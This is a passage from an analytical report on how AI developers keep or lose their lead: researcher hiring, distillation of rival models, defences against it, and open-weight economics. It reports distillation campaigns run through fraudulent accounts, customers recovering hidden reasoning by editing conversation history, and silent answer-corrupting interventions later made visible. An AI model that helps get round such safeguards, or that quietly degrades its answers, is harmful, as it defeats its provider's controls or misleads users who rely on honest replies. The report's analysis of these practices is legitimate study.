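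Later founders have found it harder to reach the front. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, and Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines in February 2025. Investors soon valued the two companies at $32 billion and $12 billion. But neither had held first place on Epoch AI's scale by June 2026, and both had lost founders to richer companies. Daniel Gross left Safe Superintelligence for Meta in 2025, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI from Thinking Machines in January 2026.

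Timing probably explains part of the difference. When Anthropic started, the best language model had cost a few million dollars to train by most estimates, so a skilled team needed much less money to compete. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, recently left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. That sum would have paid for about two months of Anthropic's compute in 2025. A new company with that budget has to find a cheaper approach or work on something the leaders neglect.

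### Can a developer buy a team?

Meta's Llama models had fallen behind, and in 2025 the company spent heavily to catch up. In June it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI, whose chief executive, Alexandr Wang, came to run a new Meta laboratory. Meta then recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and other rivals, reportedly offering some of them $100 million or more. California companies can't forbid employees to leave, but they can pay them in shares that employees forfeit if they go. A rival has to make up for those lost shares, which helps to explain the size of the offers.

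In April 2026 Epoch AI thought it was too early to judge the campaign. Six months later Meta released Muse Wonder, which did well in Arena's user votes but didn't reach the top three on Artificial Analysis' index. Meta had become competitive again within about 16 months, but hadn't taken the lead.

It is hard to say how much of that recovery came from the new staff, because Meta also trained its new models in a gigawatt-scale data centre. Google lost many researchers to Meta and others over the same period but still returned to the front, which suggests that a developer can recover without star recruits.

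Large companies have also hired whole teams from start-ups without buying the start-ups. Typically the large company hires the founders and best researchers and pays the start-up for a licence to its technology, which compensates the investors. Microsoft did this with Inflection, and Google did it with the chatbot company Character.AI in August 2024, in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. Google made the deal partly to bring back Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, who became a co-leader of Gemini. He left for OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years later.

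### xAI's lawsuits

xAI tried to use trade-secret law against a rival that was hiring its staff. In August 2025 it sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, whom it accused of taking confidential information before joining OpenAI, and the next month it sued OpenAI itself. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI on 15 June 2026. She ruled that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take its secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026).

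xAI had already rewritten its complaint once. It still hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees, as Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* explains. The dismissal was with prejudice, according to Chen (2026), in *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*, which means that xAI can't simply file the same claim again. The ruling didn't settle whether Li had taken anything.

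A company has a better chance of winning a trade-secret claim when it can trace files from the old job to the new one. Waymo, Google's self-driving company, accused an engineer of taking thousands of confidential files before he founded a start-up that Uber bought. Uber settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million. Trade-secret law can therefore discourage people from copying documents, but it does little to stop them from using what they remember.

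### Where researchers go

The best recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. Nolan published the results in August 2026.

| Developer | Research and engineering hires per person who left | Share of those leaving Google DeepMind in the past year who went there |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 25% |
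| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 14% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | |

Google DeepMind hired about 12 people for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023. Current and former staff gave reasons for the departures including large cash offers elsewhere, low morale and shares in companies that had not yet gone public. Some had joined to do open-ended research but ended up working on products.

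The ratios exaggerate how loyal each company's staff are, because they also depend on how fast the company is growing. When 100 people leave a company of 1,000, its ratio is 2 if it hires 200 people and 22 if it hires 2,200, though the same share of its staff left in both cases. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year since 2022, and DeepMind's by 27%.

At two hires per departure, DeepMind would have gained language-model specialists, with about 31 joining for every 19 who left. Zeki reports a net loss because specialists were a larger share of the people who left (19.2%) than of those who joined (15.6%). The newcomers may be less experienced, though, and DeepMind certainly lost some of its most senior people. In August its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three well-known colleagues to start a company called Discovery Loop. Google's models that autumn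 were strong, but much of the work on them probably came earlier, so they don't show that such losses are harmless.

People also move from leaders to followers, for example from OpenAI to the French developer Mistral. But Epoch AI notes that many go the other way, especially from universities, which have little compute, to companies that have a lot. In China, this movement has also helped create developers. Gul notes that Z.ai, for instance, grew out of Tsinghua University.

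Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after allowing for lower prices in China, the American salaries are about twice as high. Epoch AI guesses that this is partly why the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

DeepSeek shows that a follower can do well without many people from the leading companies. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, studied the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. Those researchers can't have brought tacit knowledge from a job at OpenAI or Google in California, though some may have learned from colleagues who had worked abroad.

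### Does movement narrow the gap?

The richest developers can pay researchers more, partly because good ideas are worth more to them. Anthropic spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, so a researcher who made all of it 1% more efficient would have saved about $68 million. The same improvement would have saved MiniMax and Zhipu less than $7 million combined. A follower may still pay a great deal for someone who knows the leader's methods, but the leader has good reason to match the offer, because it would lose part of its advantage as well as the researcher if they left.

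The catch-up equation shows how the two effects of researchers changing employer work against each other. Suppose job changes raise s, the share of the gap that a follower closes each year by learning from the leader, from 0.5 to 0.75. With the earlier figures, the gap shrinks from 12 points to 8. But if the leader hires away enough of the follower's best people to cut the follower's own progress from 8 points a year to 5, the gap returns to 12. It would be larger still if those people also sped up the leader's progress.

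Which effect is stronger probably depends on who the follower is. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta can all pay for top researchers, and many of their staff live in the same part of California, so they can change employer without moving house. Researchers moving between these companies make it hard for any of them to keep a method secret. Followers with less money, especially those in China, hire fewer of the people who leave the leaders and lose some of their own. The movement of researchers therefore helps explain why the leading companies stay so close together, but it explains much less of how Chinese developers keep up.

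### If AI does more of the research

Developers still compete fiercely for people. In June 2026, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left Google for Anthropic within a day of Shazeer's move to OpenAI. In a September interview with Lambert (2026), *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness*, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI said he saw no very strong public evidence that AI was about to take over the whole job of an AI researcher.

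If AI takes over more of the experiments, researchers who leave may take less knowledge with them. An AI agent that tries 500 training methods leaves a record of what failed, but perhaps no employee will ever read all of it. The company keeps the agent and its records. It can restrict access to the records, and trade-secret law protects them better than it protects what employees remember. A researcher used to working with a powerful unreleased model would also get less done at a rival with a weaker one.

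On the other hand, the few people who decide what the agents should work on may become more valuable. If one person directs as many experiments as a team of 50 once ran, a rival that hires that person learns about more of the leader's research than it could have learned from any single employee before. Developers would then have more reason to outbid one another for these people, and the leaders would have the most money to keep them.

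## Distillation: training on a rival's outputs

A follower that can't hire the leader's researchers can still use the leader's model through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers routinely distill their own large models into small, cheap ones. The dispute is about followers who distill a competitor's model against the competitor's terms of use. American security agencies now call this the core of how Chinese companies develop AI. If they are right, the leaders could widen the gap just by guarding their models' outputs better.

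### How a student learns from a teacher

The developer first collects questions, such as mathematics problems, programming tasks or requests from its own users. It sends them to the stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers, along with the written reasoning if it can get it. A program can then check mathematical answers against known solutions or run code, and the developer throws out the failures and near-duplicates. Finally it trains its own model, the student, to predict the remaining answers piece by piece, much as in pretraining but on better text.

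Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean used the word in 2015 for a more exact method. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and in strict distillation the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. Training minimises

loss = −Σ p(w) × log q(w),

where p(w) is the teacher's probability for the word w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible next words. Suppose the teacher gives "rain" 60%, "snow" 30% and "hail" 10%. The student learns all three numbers from one example. A customer who buys the answer sees only one word, perhaps "rain", and would have to ask many times to work out the rest. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that strict distillation is impossible with closed models for this reason, since their owners don't reveal the probabilities. What people now call distillation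 is training on text that another model wrote.

A strong model can also act as a grader. During reinforcement learning, the student writes its own answers and learns from the stronger model's scores. This helps with tasks, such as essays, that no simple program can mark. DeepSeek used Claude this way, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

### What R1 taught smaller models

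In the best-documented example, DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models on answers from its own R1, not from a rival's closed model. Epoch AI collected the results and puts the training text at only about 4 billion tokens. AIME is the hard school mathematics exam on which OpenAI had tested o1, MATH is a set of easier competition problems, and GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

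| Model | Parameters used for each token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student scores less than 5 points below R1 on MATH and 24 points below it on AIME. Most of the contrast between these gaps comes from the tests. R1 misses only 2.7% of the MATH problems, so a much weaker model can still lose few points. The ratio of right to wrong answers falls roughly threefold on both tests, from 36 to 13 on MATH and from 4 to 1.2 on AIME. The smallest student makes six times as many mistakes on MATH as R1 does, and its GPQA score isn't far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

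Someone who looked only at MATH scores would therefore think the 7-billion-parameter model was almost as good as its teacher. They could easily make the same mistake about any distilled model that a developer advertises with scores on easy tests.

Distillation still helped the student models more than reinforcement learning did. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47% on AIME when DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to it directly, compared with 72.6% for the distilled version. Small models apparently learn good reasoning more easily from examples than through trial and error.

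### How much compute does it save?

Epoch AI estimated how much compute ordinary pretraining would have needed to match the distilled Qwen models' scores. It would have taken several times as much compute as distillation on GPQA and at least a hundred times as much on MATH. Epoch AI finds such a large difference suspicious, because to compete with a frontier model, a follower needs broad ability, not just good results on one test.

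Two broader comparisons suggest smaller savings. Olmo 3, an American open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as much text. Its makers combined distillation with other methods, so sixfold is an upper limit on the saving from distillation. OpenAI distils its "mini" models from larger ones, and they do nearly as well as the larger models in head-to-head votes. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models do noticeably worse on some other tests. The first comparison measures savings in text and the second in model size, and neither converts neatly into compute. Epoch AI's estimate that distillation can save "several-fold" is therefore weak, as Epoch AI acknowledges.

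Even a threefold saving would matter. A follower that has a tenth of the leader's compute and increases it fourfold a year has an expected delay of about 11 months at the 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress, or about seven at Epoch AI's faster best guess. If distillation cuts the compute it needs to a third, those delays fall to about six and four months. Testers measured a lag of four to seven months for open-weight models in mid-2026, so distillation could explain why followers are closer than the 2024 estimate implies. Epoch AI's faster rate may already include some gains from distillation, in which case the four-month figure counts them twice.

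A rival's outputs cost little to buy. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, 4 billion tokens cost $100,000. Epoch AI thinks the Chinese developer MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, which would cost $2.5 million at that price. For comparison, Epoch AI's figures imply that MiniMax and Zhipu could have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on compute in 2025.

A follower can gain only so much from distillation. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities. Distilled models also tend to do well on the kinds of task their developers chose and worse on others, especially questions that depend on remembering many facts.

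### Why followers still need their own reinforcement learning

*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) describes distillation from inside Zyphra, a company that also does it. Developers there prefer to get examples from models rather than human experts, because models are far cheaper and less trouble. They use the examples mostly as a "cold start" to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, and the large gains come afterwards.

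A cold start is useful because the formula in the R1 paper compares the score of each of 16 answers to the same question with their average. If all 16 are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a hard problem once in a thousand attempts has only a 1.6% chance of at least one success in 16. If imitation raises its success rate to one in ten, that chance becomes 81%, so reinforcement learning will usually have a correct answer to reinforce.

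A follower therefore needs its own training environments, graders and compute even if it has plenty of a rival's answers. Without those answers, it could pay experts to write examples or start without any, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero, but either route takes more time or money.

### Who has accused whom

In February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all said that Chinese companies were harvesting their models' outputs in coordinated campaigns (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). Anthropic, which doesn't sell Claude in China, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, 13 million of them by MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

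Anthropic then accused Alibaba in a letter to two senators, citing 25,000 fake accounts and 28.8 million exchanges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models*. By September, Anthropic had raised its count for Alibaba and attributed campaigns to seven Chinese developers. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives totals for five of them, but over very different periods, so the last column shows the daily average for each.

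| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The other two were MiniMax, which Anthropic says ran a reselling service through a shell company, and SenseTime, which bought other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

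Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected, not as training examples. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's replies and saved exchanges for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days. Some contained passwords and other confidential material from people who did not know that an American company was receiving it. The forwarding could also distort measurements of the capability gap, because anyone testing such a service online may sometimes have been testing Claude. Tests that run a model from its downloaded weights avoid this problem.

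Anthropic bases its attributions on internet addresses, payment patterns and account details, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check these records. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported restrictions on selling them chips. Still, the level of detail makes it hard to believe that nothing of the kind happened.

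The American government went further on 8 September, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint cybersecurity advisory (2026). They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

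### The replies from China

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless. A spokesperson argued that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, and said some of them have disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry accused Washington of double standards and promised countermeasures if it acted against Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The Foreign Ministry dismissed the advisory as smears, Stan reported in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026).

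DeepSeek has denied training R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba did not respond when Global Times asked about the June letter. They also quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who calls the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

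The Commerce Ministry is right that distillation is common, but that doesn't answer the charges of fake accounts and misused customer data. A Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (2026), separates three acts that Anthropic groups as "distillation attacks": breaking a contract, creating accounts by fraud and secretly forwarding users' requests. Its author suspects Anthropic of combining them so that Congress will outlaw training on a model's outputs, but also calls the Chinese founders politically foolish for supplying the evidence, and notes that ByteDance had forbidden distillation after its experience with TikTok in America.

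Some Americans draw a similar line. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) proposes sanctions for industrial-scale fraud but not for distillation, partly because no one could enforce a ban on distillation. Any paying customer can turn a model's answers into training data. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert objects to the term "distillation attacks" and fears that it will discredit a method that universities and ordinary businesses also need.

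### Is distillation the core?

The agencies infer the importance of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale shows how much the companies wanted the data, but it is weak evidence of how much the data improved their models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the published figures don't measure that improvement.

Some details in the advisory are also inconsistent. The agencies list the American models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. The list includes Claude 3.7, which came out after R1, and GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of its models, but it couldn't have used them to train the original R1, which came out in January 2025.

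The agencies also say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5. Fable 5 had been on public sale for only 37 days when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, so unless Moonshot had earlier access, Fable 5's answers could have shaped only the last stage of training. Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving Fable or Mythos models, which is Zhipu's attempt to distill Fable.

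Lambert disputes a stronger version of the claim, that Chinese developers use the best American models as teachers during reinforcement learning. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he argues that they couldn't afford to use Fable this way and that grading by another model is too messy to improve a model much. He accepts that DeepSeek and others have sent Claude requests of this kind, but not that this helped them much. He doesn't think distillation is trivial, though, because he considers text written by models perhaps the most useful tool a researcher has for improving a model from day to day.

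Fedasiuk credits R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and he credits Moonshot with its own work on groups of cooperating agents. He expects that ending distillation would slow Chinese developers but not stop them. That fits Epoch AI's guess that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in compute but doesn't close it.

Zhipu offers a small test of how much distillation helps. According to Anthropic, the company set out to distil the hacking abilities of leading American models before releasing GLM-5.3. Yet in October Epoch AI still found GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in hacking. The evidence fits the view that distillation is an important shortcut, worth perhaps a few months, better than the view that it is "core". The agencies could still be right about an individual company such as Alibaba, which ran a much larger campaign.

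### The defences of autumn 2026

A teacher model's written reasoning is especially valuable for training a student model. Anthropic trained one model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of it. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reports that the first solved 80.4% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and the second 71.8%. Hiding the full reasoning therefore makes the copy worse, but the student still learns a lot from summaries.

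Anthropic already encrypted Claude's reasoning, but some customers had found ways to recover it, including by changing earlier parts of a conversation. Anthropic has restricted such changes on models released since late August, at first only for new accounts and, with Fable 5.2, for all accounts. On several models, an account also cannot use reasoning produced for an unrelated one. Other defences include identity checks, programs that detect extraction attempts, and bans, some of which came within two hours of an attack.

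In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic estimated from early evidence that these measures had cut the data harvested by 90% to 99%. The remaining data may still be enough to be useful. If Alibaba's exchanges were as long as Epoch AI's figure implies for MiniMax's, 151 million of them would contain more than a trillion tokens. A 99% cut would leave about 12 billion, three times what DeepSeek needed to distil R1. Copying a newer model that works for hours at a time probably takes more tokens.

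Defences against distillation also affect honest customers. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that developers may have to rewrite software that shortens old conversations or changes an agent's tools partway through. If they discard the affected reasoning instead, Claude may produce many more tokens, which they have to pay for. Anthropic says its detection system blocks fewer than one in a thousand harmless requests, but a business that sends 100,000 requests a day could still have up to 100 wrongly blocked. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests.

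The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend that developers subtly alter answers when they suspect distillation. But customers who can't tell a sabotaged answer from an honest mistake have reason to distrust all the answers. Anthropic had already tried hidden changes in June, when it introduced silent interventions in Fable 5 for some requests about building advanced AI. It expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026), a software developer, objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to legitimate technical questions. Anthropic apologised after widespread protest and now visibly passes suspected distillation requests to a weaker model, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Makes Claude Fable Guardrails Visible* (2026).

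A developer that defends against distillation alone also loses business to competitors that don't. Wallstreetcn reports that Anthropic turned away paid traffic amounting to trillions of tokens. When Fable's safeguards frustrated Zhipu, its staff switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, because they judged those models to be less protected. Defences will therefore widen the gap much less if only one leader adopts them.

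It is too early to see a clear effect on Chinese releases. The delay to Zhipu's GLM-5.5 may be an early sign. People familiar with Zhipu's plans partly blamed the new defences, but American chip restrictions tightened in the same month. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the closed frontier in early December. Developers can keep training on answers they collected before the defences improved, so any effect may not appear until 2027.

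### The price of withholding a model

A leader can shut off distillation almost completely by not selling its best model to the general public, because it can check a small group of selected customers much more carefully than millions of strangers. By September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which was open to the general public.

But a model that few people can use brings in little money, and recent models bring in most of Anthropic's revenue, over $13 billion a quarter at the third quarter's pace. If Anthropic withheld its newest model, some customers would settle for an older one, while others would go to OpenAI or Google.

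Delaying a model's release doesn't lengthen the time the leader can sell it without competition. If rivals need four months to copy a model after its release, the leader gets four months whether it releases in March or in June. By June, rivals may also have made progress independently, which would shorten the leader's advantage. Withholding the model makes sense only if the leader can use it for something worth more than the lost sales, such as building the next one.

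## Open-weight models: why firms give them away and what they change

Distillation lets a follower copy some of a closed model's abilities, usually against its owner's wishes, whereas an open-weight release gives away the whole model. Free models that are nearly as capable as the best ones limit what a leader can charge. But training them costs money, and the companies that pay for it may not always have reasons to give them away.

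### What a download provides and what it leaves out

A company with a copy of the weights can train them further on its own data, for far less than the original training cost. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had more than 150,000 published derivatives by August 2026, according to a count by the model-sharing site Hugging Face cited in the latest revision of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). An open-weight model is also a better teacher than a closed one, because whoever runs it can see the word probabilities that strict distillation needs. Licences such as R1's allow distillation.

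Any company with enough chips can also sell access to an open-weight model. These companies all sell the same thing, so competition should push the price down towards the cost of running the model. That price limits what closed developers can charge, because customers will pay more for a closed model only up to what its extra quality is worth to them.

The weights don't include the training data, and most developers keep much of their training code private too. A company that builds on Kimi K3.1 Pro starts only about three months behind the closed frontier, but it hasn't learned how to build the next model. It also needs chips, since even at one byte per parameter, R1 is too large for the memory of a standard server with eight H100s.

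Lambert points out in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* that customers buy more than a model's weights. They also want search, a safe place for the model to run code, and software that ties these together. Anthropic can design all of that around Claude, whereas an open model has to work with many companies' tools and chips.

### Who gains from giving a model away?

Economists call two products complements if people use them together, such as printers and ink. A company that sells one gains when the other gets cheaper. Meta earns its money from advertising, and cheap AI could make its apps more attractive. It also started well behind OpenAI and had few AI sales to lose. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that releasing Llama didn't undercut Meta's revenue because selling access to models wasn't its business.

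Lambert thinks Nvidia has the one great reason to release open models, which is that people who build on them need chips. If Nvidia spent $500 million on a model and kept half of each extra dollar of chip sales as profit, it would recover the money with $1 billion in extra sales, which is well under 1% of its annual sales. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Alibaba can make a similar calculation, because they rent out the computers that others use to run the models.

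For a little-known Chinese developer, a strong release replaces an advertising campaign and a sales force. Foreign customers who wouldn't send their data to China can run the weights on their own machines. Moonshot and Z.ai also sell coding subscriptions, and Lambert reports high demand for them even though the models are free to download. Most people would rather pay for a cheap service than run a very large model themselves.

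Some governments want models that no foreign company or state can switch off. American policy may have strengthened that wish. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026) reports that limits on access to the most advanced American models made businesses more interested in open ones. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026).

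### A model of when openness pays

Xu and colleagues work out when a developer that sells access to its AI model gains from openness. Their analysis covers two periods. In the first, the developer sells access to a deployer, a company that builds an application on the model. In the second, a rival offers a model of equal basic ability at a low fee, and the deployer chooses between the two.

The developer first picks a high or a low fee, w, and a degree of openness, η, which covers documentation and tools as well as weights. The deployer then decides how much work, Q, to put into adapting the model. Better adaptation brings more use, so it earns θ × Q, pays w × Q in fees and spends c × Q² / (1 + η) on the work. Its profit is highest at

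Q = (1 + η) × (θ − w) / 2c.

Openness and a low fee both increase use. In the second period, however, openness also helps the rival. Public tools and documentation divide the cost of adapting the rival's model by 1 + η. Experience with the original model divides the cost of staying by 1 + k × Q, where k is the strength of that learning. With both developers then charging the low fee, the deployer stays only if

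k × Q ≥ η.

This leaves the developer with three strategies. "Harvest" means charging the high fee with full openness and letting the deployer leave. "Defend" means charging the high fee but restricting openness just enough to keep the deployer. "Dominate" means charging the low fee, so that the deployer uses the model more, learns more about it and stays despite greater openness. The table applies the formulas to one of the paper's examples, in which θ is 5, c is 1, the fees are 2.5 and 0.5, and openness can't exceed 1.5.

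| Strength of learning (k) | Profit from Harvest | Profit from Defend | Profit from Dominate | Openness under the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.8 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.21 | 7.8 | 8.1 | 7.5 | 0.36 |
| 0.25 | 7.8 | 8.6 | 9.0 | 1.29 |

A developer that expects to lose its customers anyway has no reason to hold anything back. Once it has a chance of keeping them, it becomes much less open, and it opens up again only when experience ties customers to it strongly. Xu and colleagues also find that a law requiring full openness can backfire. A developer following the Dominate strategy would then know it was going to lose the deployer, so it would raise its fee at once. In some cases, the harm from the higher fee outweighs the benefit of openness.

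The model fits partial openness better than fully open weights, because it assumes the developer sets the price of its service. Once the weights are public, other hosts can undercut a high fee, which makes Harvest much less profitable. The model also assumes that both developers' AI systems are equally capable, so we can't use it to predict when a leader with a clearly better system would release it.

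### Meta, Alibaba and Baidu change course

Meta gave away its Llama weights through 2025. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark in its own apps and through a paid service for developers, without releasing the weights. Free weights would now undercut Meta's own sales. Its old motive, making complements cheap, had also become more expensive to act on, and Lambert observes that it is hard to justify when taking part costs billions of dollars. However, Meta's Muse Glimmer model has open weights.

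The signs at Alibaba are weaker. It has released many Qwen models but keeps its strongest ones, such as Qwen4-Max, closed. Lambert wrote that the future of the smaller Qwen models was uncertain because important staff had left. Alibaba's cloud business still gives it a reason to release some models.

Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, argued in 2024 that closed models would stay ahead, but after R1's success the company released its Ernie 4.5 models as open weights in June 2025. OpenAI followed in August with two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, but kept its best models closed.

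These companies mostly gave away models when they were behind or had little to sell, and kept back the ones that could earn money. An open-weight developer that took the lead would therefore have a strong reason to stop releasing its best model. Open weights can help followers stay close to the leader, but they are less likely to produce a leader that stays both open and ahead.

### Who will pay for the next one?

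Releasing the weights makes it much harder to earn back the cost of training. Suppose a model costs $500 million to build. Anthropic's customers pay more than five times what it spends on compute to serve them. A closed developer with a similar margin keeps about 80 cents of each dollar, so it recovers its costs with $625 million in sales. A commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu puts the gross margin on Chinese developers' model services at 20% to 40%. At 30%, a developer needs about $1.7 billion in sales to recover the same $500 million. If other companies serve half the model's users, customers must spend about $3.3 billion on it in total before the developer breaks even.

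Lambert therefore treats the future of open models as a question of economics more than ability. In his mid-2026 forecasts for Interconnects, he wrote that demand is plentiful but supply is "fully dictated by economics". He expected Chinese developers to run into funding trouble first, perhaps before the end of 2026, and the effect on their models to show three to nine months later. Kimi K3.1 Pro's short lag in December doesn't refute this forecast, which still has most of 2027 to come true.

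State support and new sources of funding could prove Lambert wrong. The House committees say that leading Chinese developers cover heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute. A government that values influence abroad may keep paying long after private investors would have stopped. Lambert himself expects new ways of funding open models as governments and companies grow uneasy about depending on one supplier.

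Developers are looking for ways to charge. The committees report that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. Neither step would remove weights that people already have. But if all open releases stopped, after a year the best free model would be about 15 months behind the closed frontier, up from three now, and the leaders could charge more for anything that model couldn't do.

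### How much use goes to open models?

Nobody has a complete count of how much open models are used, because people can run them privately. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that open models accounted for 11% of large companies' use of language models, down from 19% a year earlier. The economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue found that year that closed models handled nearly 80% of the text passing through OpenRouter, although open models cost 87% less to run on average.

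Use of open models has grown a great deal since then. Cloutier and colleagues report that by August 2026 Fireworks, which mainly hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's service for software developers handled at the end of March. Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker, Anysphere, have used Chinese open-weight models. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) lists customer assistance, coding and taking inventory among the uses.

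Open models' share of spending is much smaller than their share of tokens. At $1 per million tokens, Fireworks' volume would bring in $40 million a day, while Anthropic averaged about $185 million a day in the third quarter. Even that $1 price is a generous guess, because agents mostly reread old text, which is billed at a discount. Open-weight models can therefore handle a great deal of work while the leaders still collect most of the money that pays for research.

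### What closed developers did to their prices

OpenAI released o3-mini eleven days after R1, priced 63% below its earlier small reasoning model but still about twice as expensive as R1. OpenAI had announced o3-mini in December 2024, before R1 came out, so competition from DeepSeek can only partly explain the price.

The summer of 2026 offers better evidence. The table lists prices per million output tokens from ChinaTechNews' *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026), IT之家, and the data scientist Woolf's timeline in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026).

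| Model | Weights | Price in late July 2026 | Price after cuts by 21 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $50 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $30 | $20 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $15 | |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Closed | $15 | $12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Closed | $6 | $1.20 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $4.40 | |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | $0.87 | |

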